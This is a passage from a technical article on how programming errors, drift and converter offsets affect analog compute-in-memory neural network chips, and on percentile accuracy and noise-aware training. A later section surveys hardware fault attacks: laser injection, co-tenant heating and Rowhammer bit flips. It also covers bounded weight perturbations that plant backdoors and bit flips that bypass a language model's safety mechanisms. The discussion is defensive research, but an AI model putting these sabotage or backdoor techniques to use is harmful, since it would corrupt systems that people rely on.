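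This 1% assumes that whole columns are off by the full 0.03, which write-verify should normally prevent. The controller checks each device separately, so it corrects errors even when a fabrication defect affects a whole column. A shared error has to come from the measuring circuit or arise after programming.

#### Converters

Converters are one possible source. Yan and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey chapter that several columns usually share one converter because each takes up a lot of area and power.

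Suppose a converter always reads too high by a small, fixed offset, and the chip also uses it to verify single devices. The controller would then program every device in the columns that converter reads too low by that offset. When the chip reads a column of 100 devices at once, the sum would be too low by 100 times the offset, and the converter would add the offset back only once.

Whether this harms the network depends on which columns share the converter. If one converter serves all ten scores and the errors and inputs are the same, every score falls by the same amount and the answer does not change. If two converters with different offsets serve five scores each, the network's answers will be biased towards five of the digits.

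Designs that store each weight in a pair of devices have some protection. If both devices' currents are too low by the same amount, the error cancels when the chip subtracts one from the other.

#### Drift and temperature

Drift affects many devices in the same direction. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), an overview of compute-in-memory hardware for language models, describes conductances decaying towards zero. But if every weight in a layer shrinks by the same fraction, the layer's weighted sums shrink by that fraction too. In a ReLU network without added constants, the highest score stays the highest, so accuracy does not change.

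Such drift would still count as damage by the search's measure, because a 5% fall in all the scores also reduces every margin by 5%. So a strongly correlated error can have a large r for the margin function without causing any mistakes.

Real drift is less uniform. On the RRAM test chip described earlier, intermediate conductance levels moved the most, so weights with different values would change by different fractions. Heat also widened the spread between cells. These changes can alter the order of the scores, but they depend on the stored values, and there is no obvious reason they would also align with the gradients.

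#### Voltage drop

The wires of a crossbar have some resistance, so devices far from the voltage source receive a lower voltage and pass less current, as if their weights were smaller. The effect also changes with the input, because larger currents cause a larger voltage drop in the wires. If the crossbar computes the ten scores of a digit classifier side by side, those at the far end may be systematically too low.

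This error depends on each device's position, so it would recur on every chip with the same layout. An engineer would probably notice it when testing the first few chips and could correct for it. But simulations with independent errors would never reveal it, no matter how many runs they included.

Shared errors could plausibly make a network favour one class, which would reduce a ten-class classifier to about 10% accuracy at worst. Accuracy near zero also requires errors that exploit differences between images, and no physical process on the chip would obviously produce those. The weight PGD results, where the network ended up giving the same answer for every image, may therefore be a better guide than the LWC results to what an unlucky chip could do.

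### How rare is rare enough?

Engineers already build safety-critical systems from parts that sometimes fail, within numerical limits on the failure rate. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour at its strictest level. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial systems, sets a range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at its strictest level for continuous operation. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

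These limits are rates per hour, while programming errors occur each time the weights are written. As a rough conversion, if a chip is programmed once and used in a car for 10,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour allows about one failure per 10,000 cars. The upper bound from 100,000 Monte Carlo runs without a failure is already lower, at 3 in 100,000.

But the target covers all the hardware that could cause the same hazard. If a designer reserves 1% of it for weight errors, no more than one chip in a million may be bad. Showing this would take 3 million clean runs, or about 19 days of computing for LeNet. Reprogramming the chip 100 times over its life would tighten the requirement another hundredfold, because each write produces new errors.

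By this comparison, a probability of 10⁻¹³⁰ is more than 120 orders of magnitude smaller than necessary. Even a very large mistake in the calculation would not matter if errors were independent, so the main uncertainty is whether the error model is right.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the probability it produces, the estimate is suspect. The total probability of failure is

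P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a chip design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having harmful shared errors that its developers missed, and that accuracy would collapse on 1 in 10,000 chips of such a design. The second term is then 10⁻⁷. These numbers are illustrative, but almost any realistic choice would make the first term, 10⁻¹³⁰, negligible by comparison.

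Ord and colleagues tested their argument on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how Mangano, a physicist, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, although physicists had published no figure. As with the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ figure for CiM chips, outsiders had no calculation to check.

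The opposite mistake is to treat every conceivable failure as a reason for alarm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, discusses the "Pascal's mugging" objection that if tiny probabilities count, a large enough imagined disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. The essay replies that this objection does not apply when the claimed probability is far from tiny.

The objection does work against a rule that designers must consider the worst case, however unlikely it is. Enough simultaneous random bit flips could change the weights in an ordinary digital memory to almost any other values. Taken literally, the rule would therefore count against digital chips too, and designers could not use it to compare them with analog ones.

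Safety standards avoid both mistakes by treating random hardware failures and systematic faults differently. They set numerical targets for random failures and prescribe development and testing procedures for systematic faults, which come from the design or the manufacturing process. Independent programming errors count as random failures, and their chance of producing the worst pattern is negligible for any large network with dense gradients. Converter offsets and voltage drop are largely systematic, so the appropriate evidence is measurements of how errors vary together across real arrays. None of the group's four papers reports such measurements.

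## How much accuracy do ordinary device errors cost?

Random weight errors can ruin a network if they are large enough, even when their directions aren't coordinated. The worst-case search keeps every error within 0.03 and chooses the directions. On an ordinary chip the errors are random, but many may exceed 0.03 if the designers skip write-verify, loosen its threshold to save time, or use a device that drifts. An engineer working with such a chip needs to know how much accuracy the network loses under an unlucky set of errors and how often that happens.

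### The accuracy of an unlucky chip

The 2023 paper that gives the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ figure for the worst case proposes a different measure, k-th percentile performance (KPP), which is the accuracy that all but the worst k% of randomly varying chips exceed. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a network with a KPP of 0.912 at k = 1 classifies more than 91.2% of images correctly on 99 chips out of 100. To estimate KPP, an engineer runs N Monte Carlo simulations, sorts the accuracies from lowest to highest, and takes the value at position N × k/100.

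With 10,000 runs and k = 1, the estimate is the 100th lowest accuracy. On average, 100 runs fall below the true 1st percentile, and this number typically varies by about 10, so the true percentile very probably lies between the 80th and 120th lowest accuracies. Yan and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at ±0.9 percentage points.

Average accuracy can be high even when a few chips have very low accuracy, which KPP would detect. Suppose every chip of one design scores 96%, while 98% of another design's chips score 98% and the rest score 10%. The second design has the higher average, 96.2%, but its 1st-percentile accuracy is 10%.

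The absolute worst case has the opposite weakness, because independent errors have practically no chance of producing it. If the errors follow a bell curve, they have no maximum size, so there is no worst case to search for. KPP accounts for the likelihood of each error pattern, so it is only as reliable as its error model.

Yan and colleagues write that KPP guarantees a lower bound on a network's performance, but at k = 1 the bound holds for only 99% of chips. If a manufacturer sold a million chips, about 10,000 would perform below the bound, and KPP does not measure how far below. The preprint of the same paper argues that even an extremely unlikely failure is unacceptable in aircraft or medical devices, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring one chip in a hundred. The earlier limit of one bad chip in a million corresponds to k = 0.0001.

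### LeNet under random errors

Yan and colleagues tested KPP on a LeNet with 4-bit weights, each stored in two 2-bit devices. They added an independent, normally distributed error to each device's level, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ_d, called the device spread. The levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a spread of 0.10 is a tenth of the step between neighbouring levels.

The table gives the 1st-percentile accuracy in percent for five ways of training the network, averaged over five repetitions. The second column shows the device spread as the standard deviation of a whole weight's error, in percent of the largest weight.

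| Device spread | Weight error | No noise | CorrectNet | Gaussian noise | Right-censored, hand-tuned | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.01 | 97.99 | 98.86 | 98.88 | 98.94 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 93.31 | 97.56 | 97.45 | 96.89 | 98.08 |
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 70.72 | 90.66 | 95.59 | 95.47 | 95.99 |
| 0.15 | 4.1 | 38.15 | 67.70 | 87.60 | 90.43 | 90.58 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 19.81 | 39.54 | 66.04 | 75.47 | 77.82 |
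| 0.25 | 6.9 | 11.95 | 22.26 | 40.27 | 50.14 | 54.12 |
| 0.30 | 8.2 | 8.58 | 14.26 | 23.09 | 28.56 | 38.51 |
| 0.35 | 9.6 | 6.89 | 10.83 | 14.38 | 16.83 | 25.29 |
| 0.40 | 11.0 | 6.05 | 9.23 | 10.38 | 11.61 | 17.94 |

With ordinary training, an unlucky LeNet (1st percentile) loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy at a spread of 0.05, 28 points at 0.10 and nearly all its accuracy at 0.25. Ruined networks score about 10% on average, and the 1st percentile falls among those that score slightly lower, so accuracies below 10% do not mean that random errors produced a pattern like the one from the worst-case search.

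*CorrectNet* (2022) trains a network so that its layers magnify errors less. Yan and colleagues credit it with an improvement of up to 19.94 points over ordinary training, but their table shows a gain of 29.55 points at a spread of 0.15. Their comparison may also put *CorrectNet* at a disadvantage, because it applies errors of the same typical size to every weight, while *CorrectNet* illustrates the problem with errors that multiply each weight by a random factor, so small weights receive small errors.

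### How do these errors compare with the write-verify bound?

The two devices behind each LeNet weight have multipliers of 1 and 4, and full scale is 15. The standard deviation of the weight's error is therefore

σ_d × √(1² + 4²) / 15 ≈ 0.27 × σ_d

as a fraction of the largest weight. At a spread of 0.10, about 28% of the weights exceed the 3% bound of the worst-case search, and at 0.25 about 66% do. For single devices, a spread of 0.25 is nearly three times the 0.09 steps that this bound allows.

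The search reduced LeNet to 7.35% accuracy within that bound. Random errors reduce an ordinary LeNet's 1st-percentile accuracy to that level only at a spread between 0.30 and 0.35, where a typical weight is off by 8% to 10%. Because random errors are not arranged to lower accuracy, a typical one has to be about three times as large as the largest error allowed in the search.

However, the two studies' results for small random errors conflict. Errors spread evenly between −0.09 and 0.09 steps have a standard deviation of 0.052, almost the same as the smallest nonzero spread in the table. At that spread, one LeNet in a hundred scores 93.31% or less. But Yan and colleagues found no LeNet below 97.34% in 100,000 runs at the 0.03 bound in their 2022 experiment. The 2022 runs may have drawn errors mostly well inside the bound, or the two LeNets may have had different weight ranges.

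A third possibility is that the device spread has a different unit. *Negative Feedback Training* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for the weight error but describes σ_d relative to a device's maximum conductance. A spread of 0.05 would then be 0.15 steps instead of 0.05 steps, which could account for the lower accuracy. But a spread of 0.4 would be 1.2 steps, and a four-level device would miss its target by more than a full step about 40% of the time. The printed formula is also more consistent with the smaller unit, one step.

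Even in the smaller unit, the largest spreads in the table are hard to reconcile with write-verify. Yan and colleagues say write-verify can achieve spreads up to 0.4, citing the RRAM experiment by Shim, Seo and Yu that also supports the 3% bound in 2022. At 0.4, a fifth of the devices miss by more than half a step, so reading them back would often give the wrong level. The lower rows better describe devices with little or no verification.

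### Right-censored noise and TRICE

In noise-injection training, the program adds random errors to the weights at each step, calculates the gradient with those errors in place, then removes them and applies the update to the clean weights. Researchers usually draw the errors from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the spread they expect on the chip.

Yan and colleagues change the shape of the noise to a right-censored Gaussian, which sets any draw above a threshold to the threshold and leaves negative draws unchanged. With the threshold at two standard deviations, this affects about 2.3% of draws.

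Their method, TRICE (Training with Right-Censored Gaussian Noise), also searches for the best noise size during training:

1. Start with a range of noise sizes from zero to twice the device spread.
2. Train three copies of the network for one pass through the data, with noise sizes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the range.
3. After five warm-up passes, start estimating the KPP of each copy after every pass, using 300 Monte Carlo runs.
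4. Copy the weights of the best network to the other two and narrow the range around its noise size.
5. Once the range is almost zero, train a single network for the rest of the 100 passes.

With 300 runs, the 1st percentile is the third-lowest accuracy, so it is a rough estimate. Yan and colleagues argue that repeated comparisons reduce the effect of errors in this estimate.

At a spread of 0.25, TRICE reaches 54.12% accuracy, compared with 40.27% for training with ordinary Gaussian noise. Its lead is 0.40 points at a spread of 0.10 and peaks at 15.42 points at 0.30, where an unlucky chip still misreads most digits. If a product needs 90% accuracy at the 1st percentile, interpolating between the rows suggests that TRICE raises the spread it can tolerate from about 0.135 to 0.15. Most of the practical gain comes from training with noise at all. A later version, A-TRICE, adds adversarial weight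 training.

### Does the theory explain the gain?

Yan and colleagues support TRICE by applying the earlier expansion of the loss, with its slope and curvature terms, to a single weight. They conclude that a good KPP requires a low loss, a low curvature and a steep slope. The first two requirements make sense, but at k = 1 a steep slope makes the KPP worse. If the curvature is 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the worst 1% of errors raise the loss by more than 3.3 with no slope and by more than 5.0 with a slope of 1, because the slope adds to the harm from errors in the uphill direction.

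The mistake comes from approximating the cumulative probability of the bell curve with a straight line, which works only near the centre, while the 1st percentile depends on the tails. The resulting formula for the loss also has q², where q is k/100, although the preceding steps give (1 − q)², so as printed it predicts a lower loss for rarer, unluckier chips.

A real network has many weights, and the percentile of its total loss is not the sum of each weight's percentile. Steeper slopes widen the range of outcomes under random errors, so the chips with the most harmful errors perform worse.

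The link between the theory and right-censored noise is also weak. Yan and colleagues say that noise with a nonzero mean keeps the slope from shrinking to zero during training, but censoring at two standard deviations shifts the mean by only 0.85% of one standard deviation. Left-censored noise shifts it equally far in the opposite direction, so the theory predicts that both work equally well. But in their comparison at a spread of 0.25, right-censored noise beat left-censored noise and every other type by at least 8.76 points.

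Yan and colleagues also tried truncated noise, which excludes values beyond the threshold instead of moving them to it. At the same threshold, truncation shifts the mean more than six times as far as censoring does, yet it did worse than ordinary Gaussian noise. They attribute the worse result to lower accuracy without device errors.

In their March 2026 overview, Qin and colleagues give another reason for censoring, which is that the extreme values of ordinary Gaussian noise can dominate training without improving the percentile. This argument also applies equally to both sides of the bell curve.

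Some of TRICE's lead may come from tuning. Its noise size can be tuned to any value up to twice the device spread, while the ordinary Gaussian baseline's is fixed at the device spread. Yan and colleagues report no test in which they tuned the baseline's noise size the same way. Tuning alone would not explain why right-censored noise beat left-censored noise, so the measured improvement currently has no convincing explanation.

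### Other devices and larger networks

The uniform error model suits RRAM better than some ferroelectric transistors (FeFETs), whose middle levels are harder to program. Yan and colleagues modelled two FeFETs from published measurements. Levels 1 and 2 have four times the spread of levels 0 and 3 in the first device, and twice the spread in the second. On LeNet, TRICE raised 1st-percentile accuracy above that of training with ordinary Gaussian noise by up to 15.61 points for the first device and 12.34 for the second. These tests also include extreme errors, since a spread of 0.4 steps at the outer levels of the first FeFET means 1.6 steps at the middle levels.

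TRICE's largest leads on CIFAR-10 with 6-bit weights were 25.09 points for VGG-8, a small convolutional network, and 26.01 points for ResNet-18. At large spreads, even the average chip fails. In *Negative Feedback Training*, a ResNet-18 trained without noise scored 92.71% on CIFAR-10 with exact weights but averaged 10.75% at a spread of 0.3.

An independent simulator gives similar results for harder tasks. *NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software from the Georgia Institute of Technology that estimates the accuracy, speed and energy use of CiM chips. The researchers loaded networks without retraining them for device errors, stored each 8-bit weight in eight 1-bit RRAM cells, and varied each cell's conductance independently. VGG-8 on CIFAR-10 kept reasonable accuracy until the variation in the conducting state reached 20%. Accuracy dropped markedly at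 10% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and at 5% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

These percentages refer to single cells. At 5% variation, the error of a weight whose eight bits are all 1 has a standard deviation of about 2.9% of full scale, close to that of the LeNet weights at a spread of 0.10. Weights with fewer high bits set have smaller errors. Xiao and Feinberg (2021), in *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators*, found that ResNet-50 tolerated programming errors better when the analog quantities in the hardware were proportional to the weights. Dividing a weight's bits among several devices brought little further benefit over storing the whole weight as one analog value.

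Swin-T, a transformer for images, was the most fragile network in NeuroSim. With the same arrays as ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to zero at 4% variation in the poorly conducting state and 2% in the conducting state. Read and colleagues trace this to the size of the sums in each column. ReLU sets many of ResNet-50's values to zero. Swin-T uses a different function and has larger weights, so more of its cells contribute current and their independent errors accumulate. At the same variation, cutting the arrays from 128 rows to 32 brought accuracy close to the error-free level. Matching ResNet-50's tolerance required reading only eight rows at a time.

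Cells permanently stuck at one level did more damage than variation or drift. ResNet-50 lost accuracy even at the lowest fault rates that Read and colleagues tested. An error model based only on a bell curve omits these faults.

### What do fabricated chips show?

Accuracy measurements on real chips look much better than the lower rows of the LeNet table. In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) tested an IBM chip that holds about 4.2 million weights. The chip ran all the convolutional layers of a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and came close to the accuracy of the same network in software. Simulations that included weight noise and rounding nearly reproduced the measured results.

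The chip's design helps explain this. Its controller uses write-verify, and on 63 of the 64 cores, more than 99% of the cells could reach both ends of the required range. The engineers also calibrate each converter once to correct its gain and offset, which reduces the shared errors that a simulation with independent errors would miss.

*AnalogNAS* (2023), a study of network designs for analog hardware, reports measurements from a 64-core phase-change chip. The accuracy of a 32-layer ResNet fell from 94.34% in software to 89.55% on the chip. A 17-layer network chosen for its tolerance of analog errors fell from 94.54% to 92.07%. These are averages over five repetitions, and the paper's text gives different chip accuracies, 89.87% and 92.05%. Only the matrix multiplications ran on the chip, so errors elsewhere in a complete system could add to the loss.

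Read and colleagues simulated larger networks using output errors measured on a fabricated RRAM chip. VGG-8 and ResNet-18 lost about 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but ResNet-50 and Swin-T did not stay accurate on ImageNet. Good results on CIFAR-10 therefore do not carry over to ImageNet, even with the same hardware errors.

These measurements support simulations of typical accuracy but provide little evidence about KPP. Five repetitions are too few to estimate how accurate the worst 1% of chips are, and repeated runs on one chip share its fabrication defects. No one appears to have published a 1st-percentile accuracy measured across hundreds of separately fabricated and programmed chips.

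### Language models on analog hardware

Research on language models is at an earlier stage. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), the main analog studies up to early 2026 used models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

*Beyond Autoregression*, from November 2026, reports measurements on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips. The attention and feed-forward matrix multiplications ran on the chips, and everything else ran digitally. Llama-3-8B solved 74.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with digital weights and 51.2% with analog weights.

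The measured errors correspond to a standard deviation of about 15% of each weight's value. If a typical weight is a fifth of the largest, as in the earlier estimate for ResNet-18, this is about 3% of the largest weight. An image classifier on an average chip often loses little accuracy from random errors of that size, but this language model lost almost a third of its score.

On the same hardware, the loss of a much smaller language model, with 125 million weights, rose by only 0.75%. Comparing this with the GSM8K result does not show that larger models are more fragile, because loss measures the prediction of individual tokens, while a GSM8K answer depends on a whole chain of them.

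LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, lost less accuracy than Llama, dropping from 70.2% to 62.8%. The proposed explanation is that a diffusion model fills in masked text over many rounds and can leave uncertain tokens until it has more context. The paper tested this by forcing small models to commit to a token early or late. In a 45-million-weight model, committing at round 8 instead of round 0 reduced later mismatches from 0.835 to 0.265. LLaDA's relative loss of accuracy also fell with more rounds, from 40.4% with 64 rounds to 3.9% with 512, but the longer process used nearly eight times the energy.

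The paper's simulations use a noise model fitted to the chips' output errors, and the fitted distribution closely matches the measured one. But this match does not show whether errors in different places are correlated. The main simulated GSM8K test also used only three random error patterns at each noise level, far too few to estimate a 1st percentile.

*Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) studies noise outside the stored weights, in the attention cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. The first tokens of a text and the most recent ones were especially vulnerable. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) leave the stored weights of Llama models unchanged and train a small set of additional weights to compensate for hardware errors.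 This improved predictions on held-out text in several noisy settings, including some with Llama-3-8B.

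## Could an attacker impose the pattern?

A harmful pattern is improbable only if nobody chooses the errors. The limit of 10⁻¹³⁰ on its probability, calculated for a network of LeNet's size, assumes that the errors are unrelated to the gradients. An attacker would calculate the gradients and choose errors to match. Yan and colleagues found a ruinous pattern for LeNet in less than six minutes.

The group behind the worst-case searches has not pursued the possibility of an attack. In July 2023, Yan and colleagues dismissed the worst case only for "common natural environments". Qin and colleagues treat the problem purely as one of reliability and describe no attacker. Even if a computer can find a damaging pattern, an attacker may not be able to impose it on a chip. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), which studies attacks on brain-inspired hardware,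 notes that attackers cannot control every kind of fault equally well.

### What would an attacker need?

An attacker needs the network's weights to run the search, because the gradients depend on them. Many networks are public, and an attacker may be able to steal the weights of others. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) assumes the worst case, that someone with advanced tools extracts both the architecture and the weights from the hardware. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a malicious circuit added during manufacture recovered more than 90% of an analog accelerator's weights. The attacker would also have to know which device holds which weight.

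The search needs data similar to what the network will process. A small sample may be enough for some attacks. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used only 16 passages of text to choose damaging changes to a language model. Finding a pattern spread over thousands of weights may take more data, since the pattern has to harm inputs that the search never used.

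The hardest requirement is control over the signs of many separate analog errors.

### How much control is enough?

An attacker does not have to get every sign right. Suppose every error is at its limit and a fraction q of them have the harmful sign, regardless of the size of the gradient. The right ones add to the damage and the wrong ones subtract from it, so the errors reach a fraction

r = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

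of the largest possible first-order damage. With two thirds of the signs right, r is one third. At a bound of 0.03, this does about as much first-order damage as a perfect pattern at 0.01, and a searched pattern at 0.01 left ConvNet with 12.20% accuracy.

The attacker also does not have to reach every device. The top device of an 8-bit weight accounts for about three quarters of the bound, so an attack on ResNet-18 could do most of the damage by altering 11 million of the 45 million devices.

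Coarse control is much less useful to an attacker. Suppose the attacker can only shift weights in groups of m neighbours, choosing one direction for each group, and the gradient signs within a group are random. Most of the harm then cancels inside the group, and r is about 0.8/√m, which is 0.4 for groups of 4, 0.1 for groups of 64 and 0.009 for groups of 8,000. The unluckiest of 100,000 randomly varying LeNet chips would reach an r of about 0.01 without any attacker.

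Whole columns are an exception, because their weights often have gradients of the same sign. Like errors shared by chance, deliberate shifts of whole columns might make a network favour one answer, but would probably not reduce its accuracy to zero.

### Which routes offer that control?

| Route | Access needed | Finest control | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights before programming | The weight file, or the software that loads it | One weight, in whole steps | Either |
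| Interfering with programming | The programming controller | Possibly one device, in fractions of a step | Either |
| Laser | The opened chip | One bit in flash memory, several cells in a dense crossbar | Often only one |
| Heat from another customer's workload | An account on a shared chip | A region of the chip | The same for most affected cells |

The simplest way for an attacker to impose the pattern is to change the weight file, which gives control over every weight. But this cannot produce the small device errors that the worst-case analysis assumes, because the file specifies whole levels. In the 4-bit LeNet and ConvNet, the smallest possible change, one level, is more than twice the bound on those errors.

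An 8-bit weight has finer steps. Changing a weight from 182 to 189 moves it by 2.7% of full scale, which is within the bound. But the four devices that store it must then hold the levels 2, 3, 3 and 1 instead of 2, 3, 1 and 2. Two of them are off by at least a whole level, more than ten times the write-verify threshold of 0.09. Write-verify would miss this because it compares each device with the altered file, but a comparison with a trusted copy of the original weights would catch it. Chips that store a whole weight as one analog value might accept finer targets, and a changed file could then stay within the device threshold too.

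On a chip with 2-bit devices, the attacker would have to influence the programming so that each device settles on a chosen side of its target. The attacker would need control of the programming controller and more precision than it normally needs. In the circuit of Choi and colleagues, the threshold is finer than the readout can resolve, so an ordinary reading would give little information about which side a device had settled on. Some errors would have the wrong sign, but a pattern can still work when many do. No one appears to have demonstrated this attack, even in simulation.

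A manufacturer could interfere even earlier. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a study of magnetic memory in which slightly changing the thickness of an insulating layer made a network misread particular handwritten digits and left the others mostly unaffected. Such a change can target certain classes, but it does not set each weight's error separately.

### Can lasers or heat set a fine pattern?

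Someone without access to the weight file or the controller could try to disturb the devices while the chip is in use. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) describes lasers as the most precise tool for this, accurate to micrometres, but the attacker has to open the chip's package first. Electromagnetic pulses are less precise.

*Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) simulates a laser attack on a crossbar of 256 × 128 cells. In the first part of the study, weak disturbances changed the current in a column, and the size of the change revealed a cell's resistance to within about 0.4% in the best tests. An attacker could use this method to steal the weights.

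In the second part, stronger disturbances permanently raised a device's resistance from 138 to 336 ohms. The paper bases its claim that an attacker could alter weights by about 143% on this increase. But a crossbar computes with conductance, which fell by 59%. If the device started at the top of its range and the bottom is close to zero, that change is almost 20 times the 3% bound. Weak disturbances had little effect on the stored value, so turning down the laser would not necessarily produce a controlled change of 3%.

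This attack could not impose a fine pattern. Rahman and Burleson consider it impractical to target a single device in a large array, and assume a laser spot between 1 and 50 micrometres wide. If cells were half a micrometre apart, the spot would cover between about 3 and 8,000 of them. The disturbances also only increased the device's resistance. If each weight used a pair of devices, an attacker could move the weight either way by lowering the conductance of one device or the other, but only if the laser could hit one without hitting the other.

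Experiments on real memory have changed whole bits. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) describes the first laser tests on physical hafnium-oxide RRAM cells, which flipped stored bits. Other tests found that poorly conducting cells were far more vulnerable than conducting ones, so an attacker's control may depend on the value a cell already holds. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports repeatable changes to single chosen bits in flash memory, but only in one direction.

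An attacker could also use heat, without touching the chip. *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) simulates an accelerator that several customers share, made of ReRAM (another name for RRAM). The attacker is one of these customers and runs a workload designed to draw a lot of power. The heat spreads to neighbouring tiles (blocks of crossbars) and changes the conductances that hold another customer's network. The attacker doesn't need to see that network's weights.

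In the most damaging case on a flat chip, the attacker held 80% of the tiles and the provider did not inspect the attacker's inputs or weights. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.14% to 54.57%, and the accuracy of DenseNet-40, another image classifier, fell from 86.92% to 17.76%. VGG-8, which ran on a smaller system, lost only about 4 percentage points. Across the simulations, losses became significant once the attacker held at least half the tiles.

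The attack has only been simulated, but Bommana and colleagues compared their heating model with measurements from a fabricated 32 × 32 chip. Between 300 and 400 kelvins, the ratio of highest to lowest conductance fell by 40% on the chip and by 50% in the model. They regard this as close agreement. However, in the model, the whole change comes from the conducting state, which loses half its conductance. On the chip, that state lost only 21%, while the conductance of the poorly conducting state rose by about a third. The simulated accuracy losses may therefore be too large.

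These errors also go well beyond the bound. In the heating model, a temperature rise of about 6 kelvins shifts a fully conducting cell by 3% of its range, and the strongest attacks heated the hardware running ResNet-18 and DenseNet-40 by more than 30 kelvins. Heat cannot set a fine pattern either. The simulation gives every cell in a tile the same temperature, and heat lowers the conductance of all the tile's conducting cells.

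Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed research published up to June 2026 and found few fault attacks demonstrated on fabricated neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware, much of which computes in memory. As of December 2026, no one appears to have imposed a bounded worst-case pattern on a physical chip by any method.

### How do bit-flip attacks differ?

Bit-flip attacks, which change a few bits of the stored weights, are a better-documented threat. The usual method is Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing some rows of a computer's main memory flips bits in adjacent rows. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains that Rowhammer does not require physical access to the machine.

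The changes are few but can be very large. Flipping the top bit of a signed 8-bit weight changes its value by 128 steps, while the largest positive weight is only 127 steps from zero. This change is 34 times the 3% bound, and only flips of the two lowest bits stay within the bound. Floating-point numbers can change even more, because some of their bits store an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

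*Unicorn-CIM* (Li, Liang and Cao, 2025) simulated random bit errors in digital CiM hardware with 16-bit floating-point weights. Accuracy fell to zero when one in a million exponent bits was wrong, but did not change when one in a thousand mantissa bits, which hold the number's digits, was wrong.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported how much damage flipping a single bit can do to a language model. For each of three models, they tested 64 bits from each of five selection methods, flipping one bit at a time. On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits from one method each cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at least half. The method from *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), which needs no sample text and was designed for flipping several bits together, produced only one such bit. Gemma-2-2B was more robust, and the best method produced only three.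 Wang and colleagues changed the bits in software and did not study how an attacker would flip them on real hardware.

Large errors can also ruin a network by chance. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which about 3 in 10,000 of the tested bits in a language model with 125 million weights flipped at random. In 26 trials, the model became catastrophically bad at predicting text. Bounded analog errors do comparable damage only when thousands of them have suitable signs.

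Bit flips could also affect analog chips, since the weights may pass through ordinary digital memory before programming. If bits flipped there, write-verify would accurately program the wrong values.

### What does the bound give an attacker?

A pattern that keeps each error within the tolerance passes a device-by-device check, which would detect a flipped top bit or a laser-damaged device. But testing a digit classifier on a few hundred labelled images would reveal a drop in accuracy from 99% to 7%, unless the attacker changed the devices after the test.

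An investigator who knew the weights and could measure the errors finely enough could detect the pattern even at device level, by comparing the signs of the errors with the gradients. For a network of LeNet's size, an r of 0.1 would be about 40 standard deviations from the average for random errors.

Someone who can edit the weights freely has little reason to keep the changes within the bound. They could replace the whole network or make a few large changes with a specific purpose. *TFL* (2026), for example, mentions an attack that bypasses a language model's safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 bit flips. Collapsing a network's accuracy with bounded changes takes more precision than that, and users would soon notice the failure.

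The bound could be more useful for hidden sabotage. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg and Goel (2020) used projected gradient descent to plant a backdoor, which makes a network respond in a chosen way to a secret trigger. They limited how far each weight could change and kept the altered network's predictions close to those of the original. Such a network could pass an ordinary accuracy test and, if the changes were small enough, a device-by-device check.

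Garg and Goel planted backdoors in models for several vision and language tasks, but they worked in software, and their limit on weight changes did not come from a memory device. On an analog chip, random programming errors could be as large as the attacker's changes. No one appears to have tested whether a backdoor within the write-verify bound would still work.

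## What protects a network, and at what cost?

Write-verify sets the size of the weight errors, so the most direct protection is to program every device more precisely. Designers can also train a network to tolerate larger errors, or try to prove that no allowed error changes its answers. A manufacturer can also test each finished chip, which checks the errors that chip has rather than every possible error.

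### Tighter write-verify

An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 needs a weight-error bound of 0.005 instead of 0.03 to keep its worst-case accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 within 5 percentage points. With 2-bit devices, the controller must then bring each device within 0.015 level steps of its target instead of 0.09.

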